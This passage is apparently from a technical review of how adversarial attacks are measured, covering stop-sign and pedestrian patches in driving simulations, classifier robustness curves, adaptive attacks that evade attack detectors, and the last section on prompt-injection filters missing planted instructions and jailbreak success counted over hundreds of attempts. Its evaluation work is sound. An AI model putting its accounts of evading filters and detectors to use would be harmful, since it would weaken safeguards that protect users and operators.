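| YOLO v5, FTE with SysAdv | 26.0% | 62.3% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

(The 10% comes from a further modified patch.)

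The 71.2% average for the original RP₂ patch overstates its effect, because it counts every frame beyond 20 m as a success for the patch, and YOLO v2 never detects even the clean sign at that distance. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. The patch reduced detection mostly within 10 m, where a car at 25 mph can no longer stop in time, so the tracker had little to recover from while the car could still stop.

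SysAdv changes patch training in two ways. First, it trains on each sign size as often as that size would appear in the camera image during an approach. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the sign appears small for most of the approach, and a width of s pixels occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/s². Second, it limits training to distances at which the sign is detectable and the car can still stop.

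For RP₂, the first change alone raised the average share of missed frames only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but it raised violations from 0% to 90%. The average covers all distances, so it obscures most of the increase in the range that matters for stopping, where missed frames rose from 33.1% to 54.7%.

Braking strength also affects the result. In tests of the original FTE patch against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs when it braked at 3.4 m/s² (a stopping distance of about 36 m) and in none when it braked at 6 m/s² (about 20 m). The patch may not have caused all of those violations, because YOLO v5 detects even a clean sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 m, and the paper gives no clean-sign results for the gentler braking.

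Existing attacks worked better when the target was a pedestrian. A printed T-shirt design that made YOLO v5 miss the pedestrian in about 53% of frames led to collisions in 0% of runs at 25 mph, 10% at 30 mph and 60% at 35 mph. The same frame-level miss rate thus led to very different collision rates depending on speed. Again, there are no results for an ordinary T-shirt.

All of these simulations have two limits. First, with ten runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. Second, the software drops detections at random, so frames within a distance range are independent. At a 60% miss rate, the probability of six misses in a row is then 5%, compared with 60% if the frames fail together. If misses came in blocks, the tracker would drop a sign more often. But detections would also come in blocks, which would help the tracker start following a sign, so violations could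 either increase or decrease.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production car models on the roof of a car park. They printed patches meant to hide signs, which they had optimised on public detectors because the cars' own software is secret. They counted an attack as successful if the car didn't show the driver the sign when it should have. Three attacks, two public detectors and five pairings of a car with a stop or speed-limit sign made 30 combinations, and they tested each in three drives.

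Two combinations succeeded on every drive and the other 28 on none, so the overall rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patches tested on detectors other than the ones they were optimised for. Both successes were on the same car model and involved stop signs, for which the rate was 2 in 12. Three drives per combination is also very few, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate of 29%, and none out of three with 71%.

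The team then tested how long the cars keep a sign in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds. To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, a patch has to work whenever the car could store the sign.

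Wang, Xie and colleagues express this as a product of success rates. If the approach has n distance ranges, fᵢ is the attack success rate in range i, and the car has m chances to memorise the sign, the success rate for the whole approach is

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n), multiplied over all n ranges.

The car has m = d/(vt) chances to memorise the sign, where d is the distance from which it can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise the sign. The table applies this to three attacks on the detectors they were optimised for, at distances between 30 and 0 m. The middle columns assume one chance in each 5 m range. If the detector's failures in different ranges coincide, the attack's success rate is at most the lowest fᵢ.

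| Attack | Average over frames | Whole approach, independent ranges | Whole approach, ranges fail together | Published SysHA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 0.7% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 39% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The published figures average over three speeds and memorising times of up to one second. A car that needs longer to memorise a sign has fewer chances to do so, which is how FTE's 5.2% can be higher than the 3.1%.

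The team suggests that memory is a major reason why attacks on production cars fail. Memory may well help, but it doesn't explain the differences between the cars, because the one model without it resisted every attack and the only model fooled by any attack has it. The patches may simply not have worked on most of the cars' detectors.

The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety. Covering 50 m takes 22 seconds at that speed but about three seconds at 35 mph, so the cars had many more chances to detect the sign in the test than they would on the road.

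Storing past detections works for signs because they stay in place, but a vehicle can't rely on where it detected a person a minute ago, since the person may have moved. Memory also makes false alarms last longer, because an attacker has to make the vehicle detect a nonexistent sign only once.

### Time under attack

In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) score whole journeys instead of individual frames. Their robot locates itself by comparing camera images with stored ones, and an attacker corrupts some of the image data. The route is divided into zones, and the robot can travel through each at one of two speeds. The attacker corrupts 10% of images at one speed and 70% at the other, and the robot doesn't know which is which. The "unsafe" speed is the one that attracts more attacks, regardless of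 whether the robot could stop in time.

The team records the share of images taken at the unsafe speed, the share attacked and the longest run of attacked images. A robot that keeps to one speed is at the unsafe speed in about half the zones, so about 40% of its images are attacked. It completes roughly 75% to 95% of journeys if it counts as lost once more than half its images have been attacked, but only 10% to 20% if the limit is a third.

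An attack detector changes this even if it catches only 75% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 25% of clean images. After ten alarms, the robot tries both speeds and keeps the one with fewer alarms. It then typically completes every journey even with the limit at a third, and its longest attacked run gets shorter.

In the simulation, each image is attacked or not independently of the others, so long runs of attacked images are rarer than they would be with a fixed patch. Even at the unsafe speed, a given run of ten images has only a 2.8% chance of all being attacked. The average error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. In the indoor test with SALAD, one of the image-matching methods, the attack detector cut the mean position error from 0.60 to 0.25 m, but the largest error stayed at 35 m.

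### Too late to stop

Frame-level miss rates overstate the danger when the tracker or memory retains the detection through the missed frames, or when the misses happen where they can't affect the stop. They understate it when a short block of misses occurs just when braking has to begin, as in the real-car run described earlier, where confidence recovered only after the car was too close to stop comfortably.

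The SIB attack in the table above shows how much the timing of a detection can matter. Under SysHA, the attack fails if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. But a car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 15 m to stop, so it must detect the sign from farther away than that. At those distances, the SIB patch hides the sign in 99% to 100% of frames. On the same measurements, the attack's success rate is 45% if the goal is to keep the sign off the driver's display and about 99% if the goal is to prevent the car from stopping in time.

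Cars also braked late in other tests with a full driving loop. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), cars share sensor data, and an attacker makes a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the victim's lane. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 simulated runs, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst run, the victim was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

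In *RACF* (2026), a patch covering at least 90% of a stop sign made the test vehicle brake late or not at all at every stop. A patch that large is conspicuous, and plain cardboard might have the same effect. But the attack began only after the vehicle had reliably detected the sign, so a vehicle that stored the detection could still have stopped.

A person who steps out in front of a warehouse vehicle leaves much less room to recover from missed frames than a stop sign visible from 30 m. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 m/s, needs 2 m to stop, and the person appears 2.4 m ahead. At 20 frames a second, it has four frames before it must brake. If it needs three detections to confirm a person, it will hit them if it fails to detect them in two of those four frames.

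## How the result changes with the strength of the attack

The stop-sign tests varied the car's speed and the way it tracks objects, but the attackers' patches had a fixed size, and their designers decided when to stop improving them. A bigger patch or a longer search could have given a different result. Researchers have studied the effect of attack strength most precisely on image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier draws no boxes, so its answer is either right or wrong, and researchers can use a single number to limit how much the attacker may change the picture.

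### Perturbation budgets and robustness curves

The perturbation budget, ε, sets the strength of the attack. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every colour value in the image, but none by more than ε. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the standard budget of 8/255 allows each value to shift by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm limits how many values change.

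Budgets under different norms aren't comparable. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified every image at an ℓ2 budget of 0.6. That number is 19 times as large as 8/255, the ℓ∞ budget that lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. But if the attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.6 evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, each moves by only 2.8 steps.

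Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, write the attack success rate as a function of the budget:

ASR(ε) = (1/|D|) Σ I(dₓ ≤ ε), summed over all images x in the test set D,

where dₓ is the size of the change with which the attack fooled the network on image x, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the network mislabels without any attack has dₓ = 0, so it counts as a success at every budget. One minus ASR(ε) is the robust accuracy, the classifier's counterpart to recall under attack. A plot of robust accuracy against ε is a robustness curve, and it starts at the ordinary accuracy when ε is 0.

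Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, measured several points on such curves. They trained undefended networks of the same type on different image collections and attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, ImageNet has 1,000, and the CelebA-HQ network sorts celebrities' faces by hair colour. All images are 32 pixels wide.

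| Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CelebA-HQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4/255 | 100 | 99.90 | 99.95 | 99.43 |
| 2/255 | 94.41 | 97.28 | 100 | 68.26 |
| 1/255 | 56.39 | 73.65 | 99.67 | 27.70 |
| 0.5/255 | 23.14 | 38.97 | 92.78 | 10.91 |

At 8/255 the four networks look equally vulnerable, but at 0.5/255 the rates range from 11% to 93%. No general formula converts one row into another, because the curve depends on the smallest change that fools the network on each image.

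Any change that a small budget allows is also allowed under a larger one, so the share of images that an attacker could break can't fall as the budget grows. Since 56% of the CIFAR-10 images were broken at 1/255, at least 56% of them are breakable at 8/255. However, the 100% result at 8/255 doesn't show how many are breakable at 1/255.

The smallest success rate in the table, at 0.5/255, may overstate the attack's effect. The CelebA-HQ network mislabels about 9% of faces without an attack, and Lorenz and colleagues don't say whether they count those errors as successes. If they do, the attack had very little effect at this strength.

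### Why a failed attack proves little

When an attack finds a change that fools the network, that proves such a change exists. When it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. If V(ε) is the share of images that some change within the budget would break, then

ASR(ε) ≤ V(ε)

for every attack. Measured success is a lower bound on vulnerability, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real one.

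The gap can be large because nobody can check every allowed change. At 8/255, each colour value can stay the same or move up to 8 steps in either direction, which gives 17 options. A CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, allowed versions, and an attack typically tries hundreds or thousands of them.

Running several attacks tightens the lower bound on the number of breakable images. If one attack breaks 60 of 100 images and another breaks 55, with 48 broken by both, then at least 67 are breakable.

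Most attacks choose their next attempt by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the network's error fastest. The most popular one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η∇L(xₖ)),

where L is the loss, a measure of the network's error, η is the step size and P moves the image back inside the budget if the step has left it.

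This search can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If a network is so confident that the probability of the true label rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem and divided its raw outputs by a constant. The division leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the network stays exactly as vulnerable as before. PGD was ineffective on the original network but gave a much more accurate assessment of the rescaled one.

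A mathematical proof that no allowed change can fool the network on a given image would bound V(ε) from the other side. Networks with such proofs existed in 2020, but Croce and Hein did not yet consider them competitive on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

The lower bound also covers only attacks within the budget. It does not account for repeated attempts against a system that answers differently each time, and it does not measure how often a network fails when nobody attacks it.

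### Published defences under a second test

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because many published defences had proved weaker than claimed. It runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random trials without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

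"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests the AutoAttack method on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 of the classifiers. A version of the attack that used slightly more computation gave a lower figure than reported in all but one case. Some of the original papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences, so the overestimates weren't all due to carelessness.

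Seemingly minor settings account for part of the difference. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy under a well-tuned PGD attack was 54.8% with the usual loss and 50.4% with an alternative loss. With a second alternative loss, replacing the fixed step size with the automatic one lowered the average from 50.5% to 48.5%. On individual networks, the choice between the two alternative losses could change the result by up to 21%.

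Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard, which covered more than 120 defences, reflected this by listing the best known accuracy for each one separately from the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### The same attack in different software

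Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. According to the full AttackBench study, these are 20 methods, most of them in several versions from public software libraries and their inventors' code.

AttackBench compares attacks fairly by giving each one the same computation limit. It puts each network inside a wrapper that counts every forward pass (computing the output) and every backward pass (computing the gradient). It counts passes rather than iterations because some attacks use the network once per iteration and others twice, and some restart the search or tune their own settings. AttackBench stops the attack when the total reaches the limit and keeps the smallest successful change found so far. Many libraries return the last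 attempt instead, which may be worse.

The team scores each attack against the combined result of all of them, taking the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

(ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks have broken every image, and A and A* are the areas under the robustness curves of the single attack and of the combination, up to ε₀.

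Suppose ordinary accuracy is 90%, and the combined attacks lower it linearly to zero at a budget of 10/255, while a weaker attack lowers it linearly to only 60%. With the budget measured in steps of 1/255, ρε₀ is 9, A* is 4.5 and A is 7.5, so the weaker attack has an optimality of (9 − 7.5)/(9 − 4.5), or 33%. A team that used only this attack would report 60% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the combined attacks make the model misclassify every image.

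APGD, one of the two adaptive PGD variants in AutoAttack, has an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crash under certain conditions, and the full study lists five programming errors.

Four methods (σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD) consistently did best. Members of the AttackBench team invented σ-zero and DDN, so it helps that the code is public, but this overlap is not a reason to dismiss the ranking. An optimality of 100% means only that an attack matched the best of those tested. If all the tested attacks miss the same weakness, the combined curve won't show it.

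### Are the benchmark attacks too strong?

Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it alters images so much that even a simple attack detector can pick up the changes. An attack detector checks whether an image has been tampered with, whereas the object detectors in earlier sections look for people and signs. Their attack detector uses a Fourier transform to split the network's internal activations into coarse and fine patterns, and a standard classifier then labels the image as clean or attacked.

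The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for one version of this detector. They report the F1 score but not false alarms. The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number of attacks missed and FP the number of clean images flagged. Their figures fit a test with 300 clean and 300 attacked images, so the last column shows the false alarms calculated from the F1 score for a test of that size.

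| Budget | Attack success | Attacks the detector missed | Successful and undetected | Clean images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 22% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 29% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 33.3% | 18.8% | 46% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 51.0% | 11.8% | 47% |

An attacker who wants to avoid detection does best at 1/255, even though the attack fools the classifier only about half as often there as at 8/255. When a system has an attack detector, a bigger budget can therefore make a given attack less effective. The system's overall vulnerability still can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still use a perturbation of 1/255.

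At an attack strength of 1/255, however, the detector flags nearly half of all clean images (last column), so it is hardly usable. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner, fooled the classifier on every image. The detector missed 47% and 41% of these attacks, respectively, and also flagged 50% and 58% of the clean images, so it did no better than chance.

There are good replies to the objection. AutoAttack is designed to measure how many images are breakable, not to evade detection, and an attacker who expected a detector would behave differently. How detectable it is also depends on the detector. With the one Yun and colleagues built, AutoAttack had the highest rate of undetected successes among four ordinary attacks, 11.1% compared with 0.7% for PGD. The attacks in the table were also on an undefended network, for which 8/255 is excessive. The best defended networks on RobustBench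 at the time kept about 60% of their accuracy at 8/255, so the test could still separate them.

Lorenz and colleagues are right, however, that a budget of 8/255 doesn't describe any particular attacker. Someone wearing a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern changes a small part of the image by a lot and can't change the rest. Reporting the whole curve avoids having to justify a single budget, but a safety assessment would still need a reason to believe that real attackers correspond to some point on the curve.

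### Fooling the classifier and the attack detector together

Consider a vehicle that halts whenever its attack detector raises an alarm. An attack on it has to fool the classifier and also evade the attack detector. The probability that both happen is the joint success rate:

joint success rate = attack success rate × miss rate of the attack detector on the successful attacks.

Suppose an attack causes the classifier to mislabel 980 of 1,000 images, and the attack detector misses 5% of those 980, or 49 images. The joint rate, meaning the share of all images that are both mislabeled and missed by the detector, is 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%.

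Multiplying the attack success rate by the miss rate gives the exact joint rate only if both rates come from the same attack and the miss rate covers only the successful cases. Otherwise, the error can be large. In Lorenz and colleagues' table, multiplying the 100% success rate at 8/255 by the 51% miss rate at 0.5/255 gives a joint rate of 51%, but no single budget gives more than 18.8%. Multiplying the 23.1% success rate at 0.5/255 by the 0.3% miss rate at 8/255 gives less than 0.1%.

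A subtler mistake is to use the miss rate over all attacked images, including those on which the attack failed. This skews the result because the attack detector usually misses successful and failed attacks at different rates. Yun and colleagues combined their attack detector with three classifiers trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The table restates their results as joint success rates.

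| Classifier's own robust accuracy | Miss rate, all attacks | Joint rate from the product | Measured joint rate | Miss rate, successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.8% | 27.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% | 24% |
| 12.7% | 36.3% | 31.7% | 25.4% | 29% |
| 55.9% | 27.0% | 11.9% | 16.9% | 38% |

The product of the two rates overstates the danger for the two weaker classifiers but understates it for the strongest, where the real joint rate is about 40% higher than the product. In that case, the attack detector misses 38% of the attacks that succeed and only 18% of those that fail, so its average miss rate is lower than its miss rate on successful attacks. The paper doesn't explain why the product overstates the danger for some classifiers and understates it for another.

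Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, criticised earlier work for scoring detection separately from success. Their joint success rate counts an attack only if it fools the classifier and escapes detection. They report it at the threshold where it equals the share of clean images wrongly rejected, and there it can't exceed 0.5. If every attack fools the classifier and the detector can't tell attacked images from clean ones, the two rates are equal only when the detector rejects half of all images. A reported rate of 0.5 therefore means that the defence failed completely, but a reader who took it for an ordinary success rate would think that half of the attacks had failed.

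### Attacks adapted to the attack detector

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both the classifier and the attack detector and searches for a change that defeats both at once.

Malinin and Gales tested such attacks on networks trained to label attacked images correctly and to report high uncertainty about them. After 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, the joint rate was 0.25 for these networks and 0.5, the maximum, for the other defences. The attack needed far more iterations to make progress against these networks, so the defence mainly increased the amount of computation an attacker needed. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

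Yun and colleagues' attack detector uses two signs of tampering:

1. Small auxiliary networks, trained on clean images, reconstruct the activations of the classifier's earlier layers from its last one. Attacked images tend to give large reconstruction errors at one or a few layers.
2. Slight transformations of the image should barely change the output. The detector measures how much the output changes compared with the activations inside the network.

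It combines both into one score, S, and raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images cause a false alarm.

In their strongest adaptive attack, the attacker looks for a change δ within the budget that minimises

−L(x + δ) + λS(x + δ),

where L is the classifier's error and λ sets how much weight evasion gets. The table shows how the same system performs against different attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. An image counts as defended if the classifier labels it correctly or the attack detector raises an alarm.

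| Attack | Target | Robust accuracy | Joint success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | classifier only | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| SimBA, 1,000 queries | classifier only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| AutoAttack | classifier only | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | both | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| PGD with λ = 1 | both | 20.7% | 79.3% |

(For the adaptive attacks, the rates cover only images that the classifier labels correctly without an attack.)

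With the weight λ at 0.5 and 0.25, robust accuracy was 22.6% and 23.4%, so the exact weight hardly matters. If the team had stopped after Orthogonal-PGD, which is also adaptive, it would have reported 33.7%. Another attack could still bring robust accuracy below 20.7%, and Yun and colleagues list stronger searches as future work.

On most images, the adaptive attack evidently found a compromise between increasing the classifier's error and reducing the first sign of tampering, though there was some reason to expect evasion to be difficult. On images that PGD had already pushed into the wrong class, the change that increased the error most almost always conflicted with the change that reduced that sign.

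Which attack detector is better also depends on the attack budget. Under Orthogonal-PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the rival detector BEYOND had a robust accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 75.4% for the new detector. At 8/255, BEYOND's accuracy fell to 13.8% and the new detector's to 33.7%.

A more sensitive threshold helps, but clean images pay for it:

| False alarm rate | Clean images labelled correctly without an alarm | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack (λ = 1) |
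| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 88.7% | 99.3% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 99.7% | 26.0% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 99.9% | 44.5% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 99.95% | 68.5% |

Even when half of all clean images raise an alarm, the adaptive attack gets through on nearly a third of images.

Adding adversarial training to the classifier changes the result, with robust accuracy between 93.3% and 93.6% at 5% false alarms. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the attack detector. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% adds at most 1.3 points, which suggests that the classifier accounts for most of the robust accuracy or that this attack was poorly suited to the combination. The three adversarially trained classifiers in the joint-rate table reached only 75% to 83% with the same kind of attack detector.

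The false alarm rate, like the miss budget of Taylor and colleagues, holds only for images similar to those used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues measured a rate of 5.6% on new images from the same collection. With the threshold unchanged, the rate rose to 35% on images with random noise and 79% on pixelated images, although neither set contained attacks. Setting a new threshold on such images brought the rate back to about 5%, but a vehicle would have to detect that its camera image had degraded before it could switch thresholds. At 20 frames a second, even a 5% rate averages one false alarm every second.

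## Language-model filters: missed attacks, repeated attempts and faulty judges

Text filters do much the same job as the attack detectors that guard image classifiers. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger plants an instruction in an email or web page, and a language model reading it for a user may follow that instruction instead of the user's. A common defence is a filter, a smaller model that scores each text first and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. Each text with a planted instruction is a demand on the filter, and testers who planted the instructions themselves can count how many it misses.

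### Misses by type of attack

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three public filters, ProtectAI's ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Each gives a text a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is an attack. Biswas set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one standard collection, then kept that threshold for every other test. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, far below the 0.5 common for object detectors.

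The table shows the miss rates in per cent, with 95% intervals, for four types of attack. Direct injections and jailbreak prompts stand alone, as if a user had typed them. Biswas added the other two types to emails and tables. Harmful-content instructions tell the model to insert a scam or misinformation, and task-changing instructions tell it to answer in a form the user didn't ask for, such as another language.

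| Attack type | Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak prompt | 396 | 13.6 (10.4–16.9) | 1.0 (0.3–2.0) | 8.3 (5.8–11.4) |
| Direct injection | 263 | 54.8 (48.3–60.5) | 53.2 (46.8–59.3) | 83.7 (79.1–87.8) |
| Planted, harmful content | 60 | 65.0 (53.3–76.7) | 21.7 (11.7–33.3) | 90.0 (81.7–96.7) |
| Planted, task-changing | 150 | 69.3 (62.0–76.7) | 69.3 (62.0–76.7) | 96.7 (93.3–99.3) |

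At a single threshold, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 misses 1% of the jailbreak prompts and 69.3% of the task-changing instructions, so its overall miss rate depends on the mix of attacks. If it faced only these two types, it would miss about 35% of attacks if both were equally common and about 8% if nine in ten were jailbreak prompts.

The intervals for the planted attacks are probably too narrow, because the 150 task-changing instructions consist of 30 from each of five categories, and a filter may well catch most of a category or miss most of it. Half of the inputs with a planted instruction are also shorter than most real emails, with at most 19 tokens, or roughly 15 words.

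ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 both miss exactly 104 of the 150 task-changing attacks, but they aren't equally good:

| Per cent | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-changing attacks flagged | 30.7 | 30.7 | 3.3 |
| Clean documents flagged | 39.7 | 14.5 | 2.7 |
| Attacks missed if the filter may flag only 1% of clean documents | 99.3 | 96.0 | 100 |

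ProtectAI-v2 does worse than chance on these texts, flagging clean documents more often than attacked ones. The threshold that gave 1% false alarms on harmless prompts gives 40% on harmless emails and tables. When Biswas raises the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1%, all three filters miss nearly all attacks. Further tests suggest that this happens because the filters respond mainly to a text's wording and hardly to whether it contains a planted instruction.

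Biswas also asked a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each text contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of the task-changing attacks but flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents. A randomly chosen attack had a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean document, compared with 42% for ProtectAI-v2. Lowering the threshold would therefore let Qwen2.5-7B catch more of these attacks, probably with a tolerable number of false alarms, whereas no threshold would make ProtectAI-v2 useful against them.

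### How confident the misses are

The main measure in *Confidently Wrong* is severity,

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the set M of missed attacks,

where pᵢ is the score of attack i and |M| is the number of misses. S is close to 1 when the missed attacks have scores close to zero. It is between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses, although the miss rate varies from 1% to 97% across all tests. Biswas concludes that when these filters miss, they miss with near-certainty.

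Much of this result follows from the definition. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so S must be above 1 − t. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, t is 0.004, so S must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this, but replies that the missed attacks score well below the threshold, by a factor of 2 to 30. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on task-changing attacks, however, the factor is only 2, with a mean score of about 0.002. Both this score and the threshold are practically zero, as are the scores of 99% of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold.

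If the filter only blocks texts or lets them through, S makes no difference to safety. It matters to an operator who wants to send doubtful texts to a human reviewer. Biswas argues that human review would not catch the missed attacks, because their scores do not look doubtful.

A filter can still catch an attack that it gives a low score. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 gives the planted harmful-content instructions a mean score of only 0.093. It would miss at least 81% of them at a threshold of 0.5, but it misses 21.7% at its actual threshold of 0.004. Biswas reports the distance between the mean score and 1, which is 0.907, as the calibration error on attacks. The usual calibration error also covers the harmless documents, and it is only 0.062 because the 778 harmless documents far outnumber the 60 attacks. Biswas has a fair objection that this makes the filter look well calibrated, but 0.907,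 like a confidence reduction, is not a miss rate.

### Whether the missed attacks work

A planted instruction can get past the filter and still fail if the main model ignores it. Biswas therefore gave all 210 planted instructions to two small language models with no other protection and checked whether they obeyed. Software checked for a visible sign of success in some categories, and another language model judged the rest. The attacks worked in 41% of cases on the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in 43% on the smaller one. The table shows the results for the larger model.

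| Filter | Missed attacks that work | Caught attacks that work | Working attacks missed | All attacks that work and get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 38% | 46% | 64% | 26% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | 44% | 37% | 60% | 25% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M | 42% | 27% | 97% | 40% |

The last column is a joint success rate like the one for image classifiers with an attack detector. For ProtectAI-v2, it is 0.41 × 0.64, or 26%.

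The column before it matters more for the safety function, because it shows the miss rate on attacks that would do something. That rate is close to the miss rate on all 210 attacks, which is 68% for ProtectAI-v2, 56% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 95% for the smaller one. Counting every planted instruction as a real attack would therefore have been a reasonable shortcut in this test. The filters don't seem to miss weaker attacks more often than strong ones, though the intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate difference. The interval for the 27% in the bottom row is especially wide, from 0% to 55%, because the smallest filter caught only 11 attacks.

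The 41% depends on the mix of instructions. One of the seven categories worked every time, and two others worked between a third and half of the time. Biswas weighted the categories equally, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

### One attempt or four hundred

A jailbreak gets a chat model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The refusal is the safety function, and no separate score shows whether it worked, so a judge has to read the reply and decide. In large tests, that judge is nearly always another program. Published jailbreak success rates therefore depend on the judge and on how many replies it evaluates.

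The usual attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge marks at least one reply as successful. It is not the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt has the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ,

the formula that also made a rate per image exceed a rate per pedestrian. With p = 1%, this gives 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 400. The attack is no better at 400 attempts than at one.

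The average chance per attempt doesn't determine the result, because requests differ. In all three rows of the next table, the average chance per attempt is 1%:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 90 attempts | 400 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for every request | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| 2% for half the requests, 0 for the rest | 1% | 42% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in 100, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

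*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published comparisons mix up these quantities. In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 chat model and 31% for a rival attack. They generated 392 replies to each request with their own attack and counted the most promising one, but generated only one reply per request with the rival. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies will include at least one success 98% of the time, so the figures don't show which attack is better.

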